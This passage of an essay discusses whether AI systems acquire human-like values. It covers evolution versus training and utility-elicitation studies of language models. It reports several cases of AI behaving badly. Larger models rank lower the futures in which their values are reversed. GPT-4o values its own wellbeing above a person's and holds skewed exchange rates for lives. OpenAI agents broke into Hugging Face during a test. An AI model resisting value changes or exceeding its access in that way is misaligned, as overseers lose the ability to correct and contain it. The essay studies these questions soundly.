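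The critic also suggested five norms that very different minds might share if they did cooperate: keeping beliefs accurate, giving some weight to every being that can be harmed, putting the prevention of extreme suffering first, cooperating with others who reason the same way, and avoiding irreversible mistakes. These are sensible rules, but a universe with nobody in it could satisfy nearly all of them. In the Silent Bakery, there is no suffering and no one's interests are neglected, because no one is there. The list leaves out whatever makes the Bakers' Republic better, such as play, friendship and arguments about crusts.

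The critic isn't sure that it should be. Play and curiosity may be tools that evolution gave to short-lived animals, and minds that can copy themselves and read their own workings may not need them. The critic also doubts whether people could recognise an alien equivalent. If a "complex" value means one like ours, then Yudkowsky's claim that other values are barren is true by definition. If it means something broader, people might mistake a rich civilisation for one that only makes paperclips. For example, a distant observer would see only a lot of cheesecake in both the Silent Bakery and the Bakers' Republic.

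## What language models appear to value

Researchers can put thousands of questions to a language model in an afternoon, whereas nobody can ask an alien or a superintelligence what it wants. A language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Its makers then train it further, rewarding the answers that people prefer. The model didn't evolve, so it has no fruit-eating ancestors and no young to feed. It might have picked up human values from the writing it learned from, or odd values in training that nobody intended.

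A language model's stated preferences are hard to interpret. A model that picks a new medicine over a giant cheesecake may want the medicine for its own sake or as a means to something else. It may also be writing what a person would probably write, without wanting anything, or reacting to how the researcher phrased the question.

### Is training like evolution?

Yudkowsky concluded from the ice cream example that you couldn't predict what an AI would end up wanting from how engineers trained it. He and Soares reason that natural selection favoured leaving descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Training similarly keeps whatever scores well, by adjusting billions of numbers inside the model, called *weights*, in small steps in the direction that improves the score. This method is called *gradient descent*. No engineer writes wants into the weights, so Yudkowsky and Soares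 expect the wants that emerge to surprise the engineers.

They also think a model is less likely than an alien to end up kind, because it can't use its own mind as a template for understanding human minds, as human ancestors could with each other. It has no toes or nerves, so it must learn from scratch that a stubbed toe hurts. *Human Values Are Contingent* compares such a model to a robot arm. Somebody who had only seen living arms might expect a robot arm to need soft skin and blood, but it works without them. A model might likewise predict kind behaviour very well without being kind.

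Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who then put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent, thinks we can learn almost nothing from evolution about how hard it is to give an AI good values. He distinguishes three levels of learning.

| | In a person | In a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sets up the learning | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what has been learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
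| Deals with the present moment | Activity of brain cells | Activity in the network |

Evolution works on the top row. It doesn't pass on a parent's skills or habits, which each child has to learn again. Training works directly on the middle row, so Pope compares it to the learning one person does in a lifetime. On his account, each modern person is a new learner who tried ice cream, enjoyed it and came to want more, rather than a trained system that went wrong when it met ice cream. Pope concludes that engineers shouldn't reward an AI for doing bad things. He admits that this isn't easy, because engineers often use a reward system that was itself trained, and they don't know exactly what it rewards.

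He adds that evolution could hardly have made people want to spread their genes, because their ancestors had no concept of a gene. The concept of human values, however, appears throughout a model's training data, so training could give the model a goal based on that concept.

Pope is right that the lifetime is the closer comparison, but using it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose engineers train the Baker and the Doctor at middle capability, where each can only make the medicine or do nothing, and reward them whenever they make it. Both make it every time and receive the full reward, so training doesn't push either to change. The engineers have followed Pope's rule by never rewarding a bad action, but they may still have a Baker.

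The example doesn't show that training would produce a Baker. Pope thinks it's easiest to teach a model behaviour that appears often in its data, and people have left countless examples of acting on human values but none of Yudkowsky's test task, copying a strawberry cell by cell. This is a good reason to expect something more like the Doctor, but it depends on the training data. The fact that people learn their values during their lifetimes can't replace it, because children learn with reward systems that evolution had already built. A cat that grows up in the same house sees the same meals and hears the same conversations, but it doesn't acquire human values. *Human Values Are Contingent* makes a similar reply to people who want to raise an AI like a child, arguing that another species would have reacted differently to every event in human history.

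Pope also denies that a system trained to predict text would want to predict text. Human brains constantly predict what they are about to see, but people don't sit in dark rooms to make their predictions more accurate. This is a fair answer to the fear of a machine obsessed with easy predictions, but it also means that training a system to do something doesn't make the system want to do it, which is half of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

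### Values from human texts

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, accepts that evolution and training differ but is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares. He traces values to a living thing's need to keep itself alive. Even a bacterium changes direction when food gets scarcer. A language model has no such need, since a company pays for its electricity, and the model would do nothing if the power failed. Heylighen therefore concludes that models have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values", and that they lack the drive for power that animals evolved through competition.

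Language models acquire their preferences from the human writing they are trained on. If you ask a model to finish the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly write something like "wrong", because that's how people finish it. Human writers want many things, some of which conflict, so a model also has many values, which depend on what the conversation is about. Heylighen thinks that no single utility function could represent them.

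Heylighen also argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. No computer could examine them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess. An intelligent system therefore needs a way to pick out the few worth considering, and Heylighen says that people and language models use values to do this. A model asked to plan a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as a raw material, because the idea is too far from anything a sensible person would write.

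Chess is a poor example for Heylighen's argument, because chess programs can't examine 4 × 10⁸⁸ games either, yet they beat every human player while pursuing the single goal of winning. They rely on good estimates of which positions are promising. So a machine does need shortcuts, but these can be about what works and don't have to include human ethics. Heylighen also argues that no machine could remove every obstacle to making paperclips, since the list would include termites, sunspots and burrowing rodents. But a machine, like any factory owner, only has to deal with the obstacles that matter.

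His account is more convincing about where today's models get their opinions. But human writing also includes propaganda and the speeches of fictional murderers, and a good predictor learns to continue those too. He offers no experiment, but his view can be tested. If models have only a loose collection of values, their choices shouldn't fit one utility function very well.

### Five hundred outcomes

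Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that language models' choices fit a utility function, and that the fit is better in more capable models. The team, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10 per cent or an asteroid devastating the earth. They asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

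The method avoids a difficulty with the Baker and the Doctor, who looked the same until the cheesecake came within reach. A researcher can ask about outcomes that the model could never bring about, so the options don't have to be in F(c). The drawback is that the model only types a letter, and its answer has no effect on the asteroid.

The models didn't always give the same answer twice, so the team gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and assumed that

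P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Suppose that a medicine has an average utility of 2, a cheesecake has 1, and σ² is 0.5 for both. The fraction is then 1/√1 = 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the medicine 84 times in 100. The team looked for the values of μ and σ that best matched the answers, and checked how well they predicted the model's choices.

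For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The team could also estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it read the description. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time. So the rankings probably aren't just caused by the A-or-B format.

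These preferences could still be imitation. The same team told a model that it was a particular politician and asked the questions again. Its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated almost perfectly (0.98), while its answers as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated only weakly (0.13). The model evidently doesn't hold the values of all three. If it can produce orderly preferences for a character, then the orderly preferences it expresses in its usual voice might also belong to a character, the helpful assistant that its makers trained it to play.

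More capable models also had more similar preferences. Independent agreement would be the best evidence yet of convergent values, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because companies train them on much of the same text. If so, their agreement is no more independent than that of the whales with their broken taste genes.

The preferences also turned out to be easy to change, which suggests that they depend heavily on the training a model happens to receive. The team trained a small model on about 10,000 questions to answer as a panel of simulated American citizens would. On new questions, its agreement with the panel rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

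### Ten lives for one

The most widely alarming results concern trade-offs. The team asked models to compare different numbers of lives saved in different groups, and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of people, and a and b describe how the model's utility depends on the group. An exchange rate gives the numbers of people from two groups that have equal utility. If a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, while b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States, one Japanese life has a utility of ln(1) + 2.3 = 2.3. Ten American lives have a utility of ln(10) + 0, which is also about 2.3, so the model would value one Japanese life as much as ten American ones.

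Mazeika and colleagues found roughly that rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Using the same method, they found that it valued one atheist's life as much as about ten Christians' lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model might deny such preferences if asked directly.

The logarithm makes these rates look more precise than they are. In the example, raising or lowering b by 0.7 doubles or halves the number of American lives. A small difference in the model's preference between two sentences can therefore produce a large difference in lives, so the direction of a bias is more reliable than its size. The bias could reflect which groups human authors tend to write about with sympathy. It probably isn't copied directly from human writing, since few people write down such rates.

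Mazeika and colleagues made one direct attempt to detect instrumental values. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. For example, working hard might lead to promotion 70 per cent of the time, and not working hard might lead to it 20 per cent of the time. If promotion is worth 10 and missing it 0, and hard work matters only as a way to get promoted, then working hard should be worth 7 and not working hard 2. The utilities of more capable models followed this pattern more closely. When the team used absurd odds, such as hard work reducing the chance of promotion, the pattern largely disappeared.

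This shows that the models' rankings reflect which outcomes lead to others. It doesn't show what the models value for its own sake, because they may value promotion only for the money. A good imitator of people would also give the same answers, since writing about offices often describes people working hard to get promoted.

Mazeika and colleagues also had models rank futures in which one of their current preferences was reversed. Larger models tended to rank these futures lower when the reversed preference was a strong one. The murder pill argument predicts this for any far-sighted agent, but the models may also have learned it from human fiction, where many characters dread being brainwashed. Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that present models actively resist having their values changed, and they reported no resistance from the small model they retrained.

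### Seven cheesecakes and a kayak

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether trivial changes to the question would change the answers. They translated it into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the question within pages of computer code. In the two OpenAI models they checked, the rankings stayed much the same. When a model always answered "A" regardless of the order of the options, the researchers treated it as indifferent, which improved the fit. This is a reasonable reading, but it means the method counts some apparent failures to choose as data about preferences.

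Other researchers have found the answers less stable. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Rozen and colleagues found that how consistent a model's values seem depends strongly on how researchers elicit them, and Gu and colleagues found that models' stated preferences often differ from their choices in particular situations.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the claim about consistency by varying how good the options were. A model that prefers a decent cheesecake to a kayak should also prefer an excellent cheesecake to the same kayak. The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika's list and had another AI model write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. Human reviewers and a third model checked the ladders, and 100 remained. The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives,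 20 times each, and counted how often a model's liking for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. These are the percentages for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4, the largest | 41.3 | 58.6 |

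The largest model was less consistent than the middle one, although *Utility Engineering* had suggested that consistency grows with size. The test is strict, however, because a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. Seven different scores in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), so even 25 per cent is far above chance. Some failures may also reflect real disagreement about which version was better, since AI models did much of the judging.

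The two teams' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. A fitted curve can predict most of a model's choices between very different things, such as a kayak and an asteroid, even if the model chooses inconsistently between a good cheesecake and a slightly better one. The broad order of its preferences is real even though the details are unreliable. This supports Heylighen's view that models have many loosely connected preferences, but it also shows that those preferences are more closely connected than he implies. If the argument from Goodhart's law is right, the unreliable details could matter most in a superintelligence.

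Every model gave more consistent answers when it had time to reason. This looks like a weak version of what Petersen expected, that a mind would learn its goals by making them fit together. But the experiment didn't measure whether the answers became better, and a cruel agent that reasoned carefully could also become more consistent.

Sums of money raise a similar problem. Someone who would pay £30 for a cheesecake and £20 for a pie should be willing to add £10 to swap the pie for the cheesecake. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) checked whether language models follow this kind of rule when they estimate what a person would pay, and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the estimates. The models were guessing at somebody else's preferences, so the result isn't direct evidence about their own. It does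 suggest caution about exchange rates, which also depend on how much a model prefers one thing to another, not just on which it prefers.

### Would a model work for what it prefers?

Suppose an essay competition offers a prize worth 10 to the writer, and extra effort raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points. The effort is then worth 1, but it would be worth nothing if the prize were worth 0. An agent that cares about the prize should therefore write better essays for the prizes it likes more.

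Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) tried this with seven language models. They first repeated the forced choices, using religions, animal species, countries and government policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told the model that the best entry would win funding for a stated outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a certain nationality from a terminal illness. Each task came in two versions, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and one with an outcome it had ranked low. Three AI judges, who didn't know about the prizes, compared the results.

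Excluding ties, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A larger gap between the two utilities didn't raise that rate, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote the essays.

The models could do better work when prompted to. Adding a plea to try hard because the competition mattered produced the better entry 76.8 per cent of the time, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" did so 61.2 per cent of the time. When the prize would fund something harmful, the models did worse work, which won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

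The last figure is evidence against the explanation that the models ignored the prizes because no real sponsor would save 1,000 lives in return for a good translation. They didn't ignore the harmful prizes, which were just as fictional. But they may have been reacting to topics that their makers had trained them to avoid, which needn't involve caring about the outcome.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that an orderly ranking isn't evidence of a desire. That seems right for these rankings and these tasks. People also rank outcomes they would make no effort to bring about. Most of us could say, for example, whether we would rather save a rare beetle or a rare moss. The forced choices may measure something closer to an opinion than to a terminal value. But the researchers didn't test the most capable models, and they cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched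 the advice the models gave about donations and the requests they refused. So the preferences can affect some behaviour, even if they don't make a model try harder.

This makes the ten-to-one exchange rates less frightening, since a superintelligence descended from GPT-4o wouldn't necessarily act on them. It also makes pleasant answers less comforting, because a model that always ranks human welfare first in a questionnaire may be giving the answer it treats as correct without being disposed to act on it.

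Models may reveal more about what they value when nobody has asked for their preferences. During a test, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed driven mainly by wanting to understand how the test scored them. This might be curiosity for its own sake or just a means to a better score.

### Two copies of Claude

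Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, found a stranger pattern when it let two copies of the model talk to each other. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on tests made before the model's release, describes conversations in which the copies had no task, only a brief invitation to do as they liked. In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to cosmic unity and elaborate thanks, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or stretches of blank space. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to drift into from many starting points. Anthropic said it had not deliberately trained the model to behave this way.

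Part of the explanation may be that the model was talking to a copy of itself. If a slight leaning towards warm, philosophical talk grew by 10 per cent with every turn, it would be about 17 times as strong after thirty turns. A person would normally have changed the subject. Idle conversation doesn't entirely explain the pattern, though, since about 13 per cent of conversations reached the same state within fifty turns even in tests where the model had a specific job or role, sometimes a harmful one.

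The material comes from people, who have written a lot about oneness and gratitude, and a lot of fiction about machines that wonder whether they are conscious. But people have also written a lot about football and mortgages, so imitation alone doesn't explain why the copies so reliably ended up with Sanskrit. Something in Claude's training must have favoured these spiritual themes, perhaps the rewards for being agreeable and thoughtful. If so, this is a small example of what Yudkowsky and Soares expect, a lasting tendency that nobody chose. The tendency also draws on human culture, as Heylighen would expect, and is very different from a desire to make paperclips.

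Reliably ending up in the bliss doesn't show that Claude wants to be there, though the bliss may seem a good candidate for a terminal value because it wasn't a means to anything obvious. Pope points out that water always runs to the lowest place it can reach, but doesn't dig a deeper lake bed to get lower still. A copy of Claude that wanted the bliss would steer other conversations towards it, or give up something else it ranked highly to get there sooner. A superintelligence that merely drifted towards bliss might be odd to talk to for long, while one that wanted it might use whole galaxies to produce more of it.
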